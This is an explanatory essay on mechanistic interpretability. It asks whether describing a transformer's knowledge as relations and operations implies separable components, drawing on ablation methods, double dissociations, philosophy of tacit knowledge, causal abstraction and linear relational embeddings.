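# Does a modular decomposition of knowledge in transformers match separable network components?

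## Transformers, factored knowledge and removal tests

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, a design from 2017. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. The trained network contains much knowledge that no programmer put there. For example, it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "36 + 59 =" with "95".

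People who describe a transformer's knowledge usually sort it into parts such as relations and operations. "Capital of" is one relation that applies to both France and Japan, and addition is one operation that applies to any pair of numbers. The trained network might be divided the same way, with one component for "capital of" and another for addition, so that an engineer could remove either without affecting the rest. Whether the sorting gives any reason to expect such components depends on how a transformer computes its answers, and on what it would take to show that removing a component had removed only one relation or operation.

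### One prompt through the network

"The capital of France is" enters the network as five tokens. The embedding matrix, a table of weights, converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each token position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector.

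Each layer has a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The stream at position $i$ after layer $l$ is therefore

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the sum of what the heads add and $m$ is what the MLP adds. Follow this back to the start and the final vector is the original embedding plus every contribution along the way. The components have no other route by which to affect one another across layers and positions, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out. To remove a component is thus to strike one term from a sum, after which everything downstream computes from the altered total.

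An attention head moves information between positions. Without heads, the vector at "is" would contain no information about France. At the position of "is", the head computes an attention weight $A_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including its own, and then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V h_j$ to the stream. Of the head's four weight matrices, the query and key matrices determine the attention weights, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves from each position.

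The MLP processes each position separately. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives its formula as $W_{down}\, f(W_{up}^{\top} x)$, where $x$ is the input from the stream and $f$ is a nonlinear function. This is a sum over neurons, each with one column of $W_{up}$ and one column of $W_{down}$. How well $x$ matches the first column determines the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds its second column to the stream, scaled by that activation. Many researchers treat the two columns as a key and a value, as if the MLP were a lookup table.

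After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" scores highest. An investigator can also apply that matrix after an intermediate layer to see which tokens score highest at that point. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did this with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, on 225 prompts about capitals. Counting layers from zero, the country's name emerges at the final position in layer 9, and the capital outscores it in layer 10. Two heads, one in each of those layers, attend mostly to the country and carry its name to the end of the prompt. A deep MLP then adds a vector that pushes the output towards the capital. Lv and colleagues compare this process to a function call, get_capital(X), in which the heads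 supply X.

This case is about as favorable to separable components as one could hope for, yet their roles overlap somewhat. When Lv and colleagues gave the layer-9 head only a country embedding, its output included some correct capitals, so this head both carries the country and does part of the mapping from country to capital. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traced the same prompt and found seven heads that attend to the country and raise the score of the capital. What those heads pick up depends mainly on early-layer MLPs, which act at the position of "France" before any information moves from there.

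Even the location of the early steps in factual recall varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found them in early MLPs in GPT and LLaMA models but in early attention layers in models based on Qwen. The walk-through therefore shows what the parts do, but not where every model stores capitals.

Heads and neurons are the obvious candidates for removal because the architecture defines them. Subspaces of the activations and pieces of the weight matrices are less obvious candidates. A subspace is a set of directions in the residual stream or another activation vector. An investigator has to find it, because no coordinate of the residual stream is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The directions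 may also overlap if the network stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. To decompose the weights, investigators try to write the full set as a sum of simpler pieces that each do one job.

### Operators and operands

Researchers commonly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object: (France, capital-of, Paris). Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, for instance, work with five relations of this sort, from a country's official language to the instrument a musician plays. An arithmetic problem consists of an operation and some numbers. Both have the same shape:

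- capital_of(France) = Paris
- add(36, 59) = 95

An operator is the reusable part of an item of knowledge, such as "capital of" or addition, and an operand is what it applies to, such as France or the two numbers being added. A factored description covers many items with a smaller set of operators and operands, whereas a listiform description gives each item its own line and shares nothing between lines. For five relations and 200 countries, the list has 1,000 lines, while the factored description names only the 205 relations and countries. For sums of two two-digit numbers, the list has 8,100 lines, and the factored description needs one operation and 90 numbers.

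This counting hides a difference between the two examples. Anyone who can add gets 95 from 36 and 59 with no further information, but "France" and "capital of" give "Paris" only if one of them already has "Paris" stored with it. So the 205 items have to be rather large, because together they still hold a thousand answers. Factoring geography mostly reduces what must be stored about how to look things up, while factoring addition also reduces the number of stored answers.

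Factoring is useful to experimenters mainly because it supplies matched prompts. They can hold the operator fixed and vary an operand, as Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) do in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* when they pair 86 + 15 with 86 + 16. They can also keep the operand, such as France, and change the operator from capital to language. Whatever changes inside the network between the two prompts may represent the part that varied. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports some attention heads that attend mainly to the subject, others that attend mainly to the relation, and mixed heads that do both at once. The first two kinds suggest separate components for operands and operators, but the mixed heads don't fit that division.

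### Taking a part out

Ablating a component means replacing its output and measuring what the model loses. A replacement is necessary because a transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) observes. Three replacements are common. They are easiest to compare if we write the component's output on a prompt $x$ as an average plus a deviation, $\mu + \delta(x)$, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads.

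Zero ablation replaces the component's output with 0, which removes both the average $\mu$ and the deviation $\delta(x)$. Mean ablation replaces the output with $\mu$, which keeps the component's constant contribution but removes its information about the current prompt. Resample ablation replaces the output with $\mu + \delta(x')$, the component's output on another prompt $x'$, so later layers receive an ordinary value with information about the wrong prompt.

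Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling can each mislead. If a head adds the same large constant on every prompt, later layers will have learned to depend on it, so zeroing the head may severely disrupt the model even though the head carries no information about the prompt. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) raises this concern and uses mean ablation instead. Setting all the first-layer heads of a small model to their averages raised the error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests that their outputs barely depended on the input. Mean ablation disrupts later layers less, but an average over many prompts may be a vector that no single prompt produces. Resampling avoids this problem but can add misleading information from the other prompt. If that prompt was about Italy, the component now favors "Rome", and a wrong answer may reflect this more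 than the loss of the original information.

The choice of replacement prompts also determines which factor the test removes. Lv and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over prompts that used the same template but named various countries. This removes "France" but keeps "capital of". The output of a head that carried only the relation would therefore not change, and the head would look useless. Detecting such a head requires replacement prompts that vary the relation.

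The choice of replacement method matters more when more of the network is replaced. Han and colleagues removed small sets of neurons, 0.1 percent of the total, and got similar results with all three methods. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the damage from removing the parts that mattered for a prediction scored 81 percent with zeros, 74 percent with means and 75 percent with resampling. But keeping those parts and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampling. The method therefore deserves closer scrutiny when a paper claims that a few parts are sufficient than when it claims that they are necessary.

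### What a removal has to show

A component is necessary for a function if removing it impairs the function. Since removing almost anything does some harm, the claim needs a baseline. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, study circuits, meaning small sets of components that together produce some behaviour, and compare the removal of each circuit with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

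$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}$$

If an intact model scores 90 percent, and its score falls to 80 percent without the random set and to 20 percent without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 20)/90, or about 0.67.

Components are sufficient for a function if they can restore it by themselves. The strictest test keeps those components and replaces the rest of the network. Elhelo and colleagues use a milder test. They overwrite "France" in the prompt with a meaningless placeholder, run the model, and restore only the chosen components' activations from a run on the original prompt. If the model answers "Paris" again, those components carried enough information to identify the answer, although the rest of the network was still available to process it.

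Neither property guarantees that a component is specific, meaning that removing it leaves other functions intact. The embedding matrix, for example, is necessary for naming capitals, but also for everything else the model does. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, four of the seven heads that bring in the capital also do the copying in unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani measure specificity as the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they remove other tasks' circuits. A difference near zero means that the circuit is not specific to its task.

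The most demanding test checks whether removing part A impairs function A but spares function B, and whether removing part B does the reverse. Neuropsychologists, who infer how the mind is organised from what patients lose after brain injury, call this pattern a double dissociation. Here are accuracies, in percent, for two imaginary networks.

| | Capitals | Official languages |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, intact | 95 | 94 |
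| Network 1 without part P | 12 | 92 |
| Network 1 without part Q | 93 | 15 |
| Network 2, intact | 95 | 94 |
| Network 2 without part R | 40 | 90 |
| Network 2 without part S | 15 | 35 |

Network 1 passes the test and Network 2 fails. Someone who had removed only part R from Network 2 might well have concluded that R was the "capital of" module. But the row for S shows that capitals suffer more than languages whichever part is removed, so both functions may run on the same machinery, with recall of capitals more easily disrupted. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a damaged knee that stops a person running but not walking, even though both use the knee. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), describes a similar pattern that Karl Lashley found in rats. They lost the habit of a complex maze after damage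 to more than 15 percent of the cortex, wherever the damage fell, but kept the habit of a simpler maze with up to half the cortex damaged.

A double dissociation does not prove that there are separate modules, though Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, thought "conclusive proof" required one. Davies argues that the step from a double dissociation to separate modules is an inference to the best explanation, and rival explanations exist. Malharin and colleagues trained ten small networks to map spellings to meanings, made ten copies of each, and deleted random connections between the spelling units and the meaning units. Most damaged copies did worse on abstract words, but some did worse on concrete ones, so damage to a single layer had produced both halves of a double dissociation.

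The training data can also shape the pattern. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, found that in one model of word meaning, adding noise to the weights harmed the naming of animals more than the naming of artefacts, while cutting connections harmed naming in both categories. When they trained the model on a different set of items, cutting connections harmed the naming of artefacts more than the naming of animals. They traced these differences to statistics of the training items.

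Transformers allow better controls than studies of patients with brain damage. The experimenter can name two parts in advance, remove exactly those, and measure the damage on fresh prompts, which rules out trying a hundred lesions and picking two that fit by chance. A double dissociation is then strong evidence, and *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses it to define modularity in a network. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because it counts only against the parts tested, and Network 2 might still divide cleanly into others.

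### The question

A factored description of a transformer is a claim about what the model knows, not about how the network is built. A component of the network is separable if removing it destroys one function and leaves others nearly intact. The question is how much the truth of a factored description should raise our confidence that the network has separable components.

The facts can be laid out in a grid with a row for each relation, a column for each country and an answer in every cell. If the network matches the factored description, removing one component erases the "capital of" row but leaves languages and currencies intact, and removing another erases the France column but leaves Italy intact. If the network is more like a list, single cells can be erased, and a row has to be erased cell by cell. A third possibility is that no component can be removed to erase a cell without also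 damaging neighbouring cells. All three networks could fill in the grid perfectly before anything is removed. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related distinction between structural decomposition, which divides a network by its architecture, and semantic decomposition, which has to preserve what the network does. Structural decomposition guarantees little about behaviour.

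Much practical work depends on the answer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list decomposition as the first step in reverse engineering a network, before describing the parts and checking the descriptions. They hold that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers. If the right parts are something else, interpretability researchers have to find them before they can explain how a network works.

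Editing a fact, for example after a country moves its capital, means changing one cell and nothing else. Li and Subramani point out that model editing and some safety interventions assume that circuits are modular enough to allow this. Elhelo and colleagues note that an edit aimed at one question format may leave the old answer in place for another, such as multiple choice.

Separability matters most for hazardous knowledge. A developer may want to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous while keeping the rest of its biology, which requires the dangerous part to be separable. If the dangerous knowledge shares operators with ordinary virology, a deletion thorough enough to work will damage the virology too. If the model stores the dangerous knowledge as many separate items, the developer has to find them all.

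## Why a factored description need not match separate parts

Correct answers alone therefore cannot show whether a network resembles a list or a factored description. Philosophers of language faced the same problem with human speakers in the 1980s. They proposed looking at which abilities a speaker gains and loses together.

### A language of 100 sentences

In his 1981 paper *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, giving 100 sentences. Suppose $a$ names Ann, $b$ names Bob, $F$ means "is bald" and $G$ means "is tall". Then $Fa$ means that Ann is bald, and $Gb$ means that Bob is tall. Martin Davies took up the example in his 1989 paper *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge*, where he asked when a network counts as knowing one theory of a language rather than another.

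One theory of this language is a list of 100 axioms, each of which gives the meaning of one whole sentence. Another has 20 axioms, ten for the names and ten for the predicates. To get the meaning of $Fa$ from the shorter theory takes two axioms and a substitution:

1. A sentence that joins $F$ to a name is true if and only if the thing named is bald.
2. $a$ names Ann.
3. So $Fa$ is true if and only if Ann is bald.

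Evans's own version has 21 axioms because he gives the rule for joining names to predicates a separate axiom. Here the predicates are operators and the names are operands. Both theories yield the same 100 meanings, so a speaker who understands all 100 sentences fits either theory.

Damage would affect the two kinds of speaker differently. Suppose the speaker's brain has one part for each axiom, and an injury destroys one part. A speaker with the list loses one sentence. A speaker with the factored theory who loses the part for $F$ loses ten sentences, $Fa$ to $Fj$, and keeps the other 90. Losing the part for $a$ also removes ten sentences, and losing both parts removes 19, because $Fa$ is in both sets. No loss of a single part removes only $Fa$ for this speaker. The two speakers also learn differently. After learning a new predicate from two sentences, the speaker with the factored theory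 can immediately understand it with the other eight names, while the speaker with the list has eight more entries to learn.

A speaker with the list could lose exactly the ten $F$ sentences, but how likely this is depends on how the entries are arranged. If an injury destroyed ten entries at random, the chance that all ten would share a predicate or a name is about one in 870 billion. If the entries were stored side by side in order of predicate, one injury could easily destroy all ten $F$ entries. Losing exactly these ten sentences is therefore strong evidence against a scattered list but much weaker evidence against a sorted one. To rule out the sorted list, an investigator would have to try smaller injuries and check whether the speaker ever loses $Fa$ but keeps $Fb$.

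Under Evans's criterion, a speaker tacitly knows the 20-axiom theory only if, for each axiom, a single state of the speaker helps to cause the right response to all ten sentences that depend on it. Davies generalized this to require that wherever the derivations of several sentences share a step, the processes by which the speaker understands those sentences share a cause. The sorted list fails this test because each of its entries is a separate cause, however close together the entries are. Researchers now run a version of the test on transformers by looking for one mask that removes a fact and another that removes a task.

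Crispin Wright (1986) contrasts Evans's view with the idea that speakers implicitly believe the axioms. For Evans, the axioms describe dispositions, so which theory is right depends on the physical states underlying those dispositions.

### Theory, processing and hardware

Davies distinguishes modularity at three levels. A theory is modular if it has separate axioms, so that a theorist can remove one and keep the rest. A system's processing is modular if it has a separate processing component for each axiom. The physical system is modular if those components occupy separate pieces of tissue or hardware.

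Modularity of the theory does not guarantee modular processing, because the 20-axiom theory is true of Evans's language even if every speaker has memorised a phrasebook of 100 sentences. Nor does modular processing guarantee modular hardware. A computer program can have twenty tidy subroutines that all run on the same processor, with the instructions for each one scattered across memory. A programmer can delete one subroutine cleanly, but someone who drills a hole in the processor will not find a place that disables just that one. (The sorted list shows that the inference fails in the other direction too, since it has a separate place for each predicate but no shared cause.)

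Networks fall between the second and third levels. Paul Smolensky describes a connectionist model as a large network of simple units that influence one another through weighted connections. Describing a network by its units and weights gives more detail than listing its processing steps, but leaves out the physics of the chip. Davies argues that at this intermediate level networks characteristically depart from modularity, so that a factored theory is only approximately true of them.

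A predicate's effect on a hidden unit can depend on the name it appears with. Suppose the unit outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The predicate $F$ adds 2 to the input, the name $a$ adds 1, $b$ subtracts 3 and $c$ subtracts 1. With $a$, adding $F$ raises the unit's output from 1 to 3. With $c$, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and with $b$ the output stays at 0. So $F$ has no fixed effect on the output, and cutting its connection to the unit would lower the output by 2 for $Fa$ but leave it unchanged for $Fb$.

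In a network with thousands of such units, the differences might largely cancel, leaving $F$ with nearly the same effect in all ten sentences. The 20-axiom theory would then be nearly true, which might be close enough for an engineer. But the differences might not cancel. Davies's argument undermines the assumption that a network which answers all 100 sentences correctly must contain something that makes the same contribution to all ten $F$ sentences. It doesn't show how good the approximation is in any given network, and it doesn't apply to a network that happens to keep a separate group of units for each predicate.

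### A network that stores 16 propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, built a small network to make a more radical case against the everyday idea that beliefs are separate items. On this idea, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau can infer that the butler is lying from his belief about a closed hotel, without using his belief about a cancelled train, which would have supported the same conclusion. Ramsey and colleagues call this idea propositional modularity. It holds that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and can each be active or idle on a given occasion.

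Ramsey and colleagues' Network A has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights and biases in total. They trained it to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false), until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly judged "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. They could find no part of the network that represented any single proposition. Many weights and all the hidden units seemed to take part in every judgement, so they thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur had played a role in a judgement about cats.

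Some of this mixing is unavoidable, even though the input code is itself factored, with eight units for the subject and eight for the predicate. The network has to rate "fish" plus "scales" and "dogs" plus "legs" as true, and "fish" plus "legs" and "dogs" plus "scales" as false. It can't do this by adding a score for the subject to a score for the predicate and checking whether the total exceeds a threshold. Both true totals would have to be above the threshold and both false totals below it, but the two true totals add up to the same sum as the two false ones, because both pairs use the same four scores. At least some hidden units must therefore respond to combinations of subject and predicate.

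Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable piece corresponded to the new proposition. But two networks trained on the same 16 propositions from different random starting weights would also usually differ throughout, so widespread differences do not show that the extra proposition is spread throughout Network B. A removal test would have been more informative, but they did not report one.

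They considered the objection that the network might store its propositions separately in some way nobody had noticed. They conceded that they could not rule this out and that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they put the burden of proof on the critic. One suggestion was that each proposition has its own pattern of activity across the four hidden units. They answered that such a pattern exists only while the network is processing that proposition, whereas people go on believing that kangaroos are marsupials when they are thinking about something else. This distinction also matters for removing knowledge from a transformer, because a distinct pattern of activations for each fact does not imply that a distinct set of weights produces it.

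Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that such networks have no separate part for each proposition but denies that this is a reason to doubt that beliefs exist. Something can be discrete at one level of description without being discrete at the level below. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as a single item with a distinctive effect, although its chemical structure may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Likewise, a belief could have its own causes and effects even if the network encodes it in weights shared with many other beliefs. Egan adds that someone could still change a single belief by adjusting the weights, though how to do so may be far from obvious.

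If Egan is right, whether a fact can be lost on its own is a separate question from whether the network has a part whose removal would lose it. Retraining might erase one fact by making small changes to thousands of weights, none of them specific to that fact. The fact would then be discrete in Egan's sense, even though there would be no separable component to delete.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, challenged another step in the argument of Ramsey and colleagues, the assumption that if several representations share the same units and connections, then whenever one is causally active, all of them are. They built a simple network as a counterexample. According to Egan, a single representation can be added to or deleted from this network even though it is stored in distributed form. Ramsey's side replied that the network's causally discrete features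 were not truly distributed. Even if that is correct, Ramsey and colleagues are left with a narrower claim than their original one, because whether a code is "truly" distributed now depends partly on whether anyone can find discrete causes in it.

### Symbols and sums of vectors

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) took the opposing view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, arguing that minds must have separate parts for the elements of a thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a regularity they call systematicity. If the first thought is a structure built from symbols for John, Mary and loving, then the second needs only the same symbols in a different arrangement. A network with one node for each whole thought could have either node without the other, so the regularity would depend on how the network happened to be wired. They conclude that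 the mind is not connectionist at the level where its states represent the world.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument gives some support to shared processing but little to separable hardware. It resembles Evans's point about learning, since a system that reuses its parts can handle new combinations without learning each one separately. But Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accept that a network could implement a symbolic architecture, with the symbols visible at one level of description and only units and connections visible below it, so the symbol for John might have no neurons of its own.

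Smolensky's answer was a way to build structured representations out of vectors, called tensor products, which he set out in full in 1990. Each constituent gets a vector (the "filler"), and so does each position in the structure (the "role"). Multiplying a filler by its role gives a table of numbers, and the representation of the whole thought is the sum of these tables. For "John loves Mary", let John be (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). Then:

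$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network holds only the four numbers on the right, one for each of four neurons, and each number depends on both John and Mary. The lover and the beloved can still be recovered exactly. Adding the two numbers in each row and halving the result gives (1, 2), which is John, the lover. Subtracting the second number in each row from the first and halving the result gives (3, 1), which is Mary, the beloved.

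Suppose we want to remove John. Setting the first neuron to zero changes the decoded lover to (−1, 2) and the decoded beloved to (1, 1), so both are wrong. Subtracting the first table makes the lover (0, 0), and the beloved is still Mary. John is therefore separable in this representation, but only if we know which combination of neurons to subtract (a rotated subspace, in later terminology). This requires linearly independent role vectors, so with three roles in two dimensions, the decodings would start to interfere.

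Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the representation of John has no causal role here, because the network contains the sum and not the tables that went into it. That conclusion seems hasty, because if a later layer reads the lover by adding and halving, its input depends on John and not on Mary, which is the kind of dependence Evans's criterion requires. If later layers use the four numbers in some other way, the objection stands. Either way, Smolensky chose the vectors by hand, so his construction shows only that a network could combine factored content with shared neurons. Finding out whether training produces anything similar would take experiments.

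### Reading an algorithm into a network

If investigators can look for parts in combinations of neurons, they need to limit which combinations count, or they may find whatever they look for. The usual method, causal abstraction, starts with a proposed algorithm that has named intermediate variables, such as one for the country and another for the relation. The investigator runs the network on "The capital of France is" and on "The official language of Japan is", then copies the part that supposedly holds the country from the second run into the first. If the algorithm is right, the network should now answer "Tokyo". The measure of fit is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

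To pick out the piece, the investigator maps a layer's activations to a new vector of the same length, with certain coordinates reserved for each variable. The mapping must be invertible so that the altered vector can go back into the network. The pieces are sets of neurons if the mapping leaves the activations unchanged, and subspaces if it rotates them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping can be any invertible function, then under their assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, so a fit no longer distinguishes between algorithms.

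The proof relies mainly on two of those assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations, so every layer retains enough information to identify the whole prompt. A sufficiently flexible mapping can therefore recover the prompt, compute the value that the algorithm's variable would have, and write it into the reserved coordinates. The second is that for every possible answer, each layer has some activation vector that leads to it. After a swap, the mapping can send the altered coordinates to whichever vector produces the answer that the algorithm predicts. The other assumptions are that the inputs are countable, that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task. Both of Evans's theories would pass this test on the same network, so a perfect score would reflect the power of the mapping and could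 not show which theory the network's causal structure resembles.

The effect also appears in practice, including in models that do not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences that mention two people and end with one giving something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appeared. With a flexible mapping, swaps gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time in untrained language models with random weights. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible mapping scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, including before the model began to master the task around step 3,000.

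Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They also give a small example of a loose mapping. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or differ within both pairs. The natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. The example circuit has two intermediate parts, one that checks the first pair and one that works out the final answer directly from all four objects. No part checks the second pair, but an investigator can define a new variable, "whether the two parts agree", which always equals the result for the second pair. Under this relabelling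 the circuit implements the natural algorithm, although deleting the part that checks the first pair would not change any answer.

Several explanations can fit the same network even without exotic mappings. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once (2025)* reports several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour, several interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms that fit the same network, and one algorithm that fits different subspaces of it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* notes that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under corresponding interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A claim about location also requires assigning each of the algorithm's variables its own non-overlapping block of the network's variables.

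Several restrictions on the mapping can make a match informative again. The most common is to allow only linear mappings, usually rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for linear mappings rose roughly in step with the model's performance, as it should if the variable formed during training. But the restriction is justified only if networks store the relevant variables linearly. When that is in doubt, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

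The mapping must also work on inputs that were not used to fit it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on sentences with new names, it fit far worse. Geiger and colleagues accept even a contrived mapping as an implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets someone control the network, but they think an algorithm explains a system only if it helps predict what the system will do in new cases. For example, a child who uses the natural algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare pairs of arrows.

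Even a linear mapping that works on new examples can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed how a mapping can combine two unrelated directions in a layer's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. In Pythia-1b, they found a mapping under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. They then looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. If the model uses such a variable, copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. They could not find the variable with rotations alone, but they could with a rotation followed by a further linear map on just two dimensions.

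When Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8 percent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 percent when intact and about the same when they deleted two random dimensions. The subspace could control the carry, but addition barely depended on it. Other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing one, so this result does not prove that the model never uses the subspace. Swaps alone would have led an investigator to report a separate component for carrying the 1.

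## Relations as linear operators on subjects

A matrix is the simplest mathematical object that could serve as an operator. If one matrix turned a network's vector for France into its vector for Paris, and did the same for Japan and Tokyo and every other country and its capital, that matrix would represent the relation "capital of". Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed representing relations as matrices in 2001, under the name linear relational embedding (LRE). In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) looked for the same kind of representation in language models that were not designed to use it.

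### How to fit an operator

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the residual stream at the last token of "Miles Davis" after some middle layer. Let $o$ be the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt, from which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function $F$ that takes $s$ to $o$. An LRE replaces that function with one matrix and one constant vector:

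$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

To find $W$ and $b$, Hernandez and colleagues differentiate the model. The Jacobian $J_i$ at a subject $s_i$ is a table of derivatives, which records how much each entry of $o$ would change if each entry of $s$ changed slightly. Close to $s_i$, then, $F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i)$. Averaging this over eight subjects gives

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

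The multiplier $\beta$ is needed because $W$ alone underestimates how much $o$ changes. The method requires no training, only derivatives of the existing model.

An LRE's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which its top next token matches the model's. Hernandez and colleagues measured it for 47 relations, from the instrument a musician plays to the past tense of a verb. In 48 percent of the relations, the LRE matched the model's answers for more than half of the subjects. LREs did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods tested matched its answers for more than 6 percent of them.

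Some of these failures may be due to the method. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how a model would answer a question about a sentence's tense. The probe succeeded on two models where LREs failed. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also reports that answers are linearly encoded in a form that Hernandez and colleagues had looked for but not found. Trained probes and more data for each relation made this encoding detectable. A poor LRE is therefore only weak evidence that a relation has no linear operator.

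Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* that a high faithfulness score can also mislead, because faithfulness is easy to achieve when a model gives the same answer to nearly everything. They preferred causality, a second measure from the original work. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, the investigator uses the LRE backwards to find the change in $s$ that should turn the output from "trumpet" to "guitar". The investigator then makes that change inside the model and checks whether it predicts "guitar". By this measure, an LRE's quality correlated at 0.82 with how often the relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. In OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, good LREs consistently formed once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times, whether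 early or late in training.

### Forty-seven matrices in under a million numbers

If every relation had its own operator, the operators for unrelated relations should have little in common. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to compress the operators. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, so each relation's matrix has almost 17 million entries, and all 47 together have about 788 million.

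Their compressed version, a tensor network, builds each matrix from shared ingredients. In the simpler of their two designs, the matrix for relation $r$ is

$$W_r = P_o \left(\sum_k u_k(r)\, T_k\right) P_s$$

Here $P_s$ shrinks the subject's vector to a short one, $P_o$ expands the result back to full length, and all relations share the small matrices $T_k$. Only the mixing weights $u_k(r)$, which another shared matrix computes from the relation's embedding, differ between relations such as "capital of" and "plays the instrument". With short vectors of 50 entries and eight matrices $T_k$, one of the sizes in the paper's search, the shared matrices have about 462,000 parameters in total.

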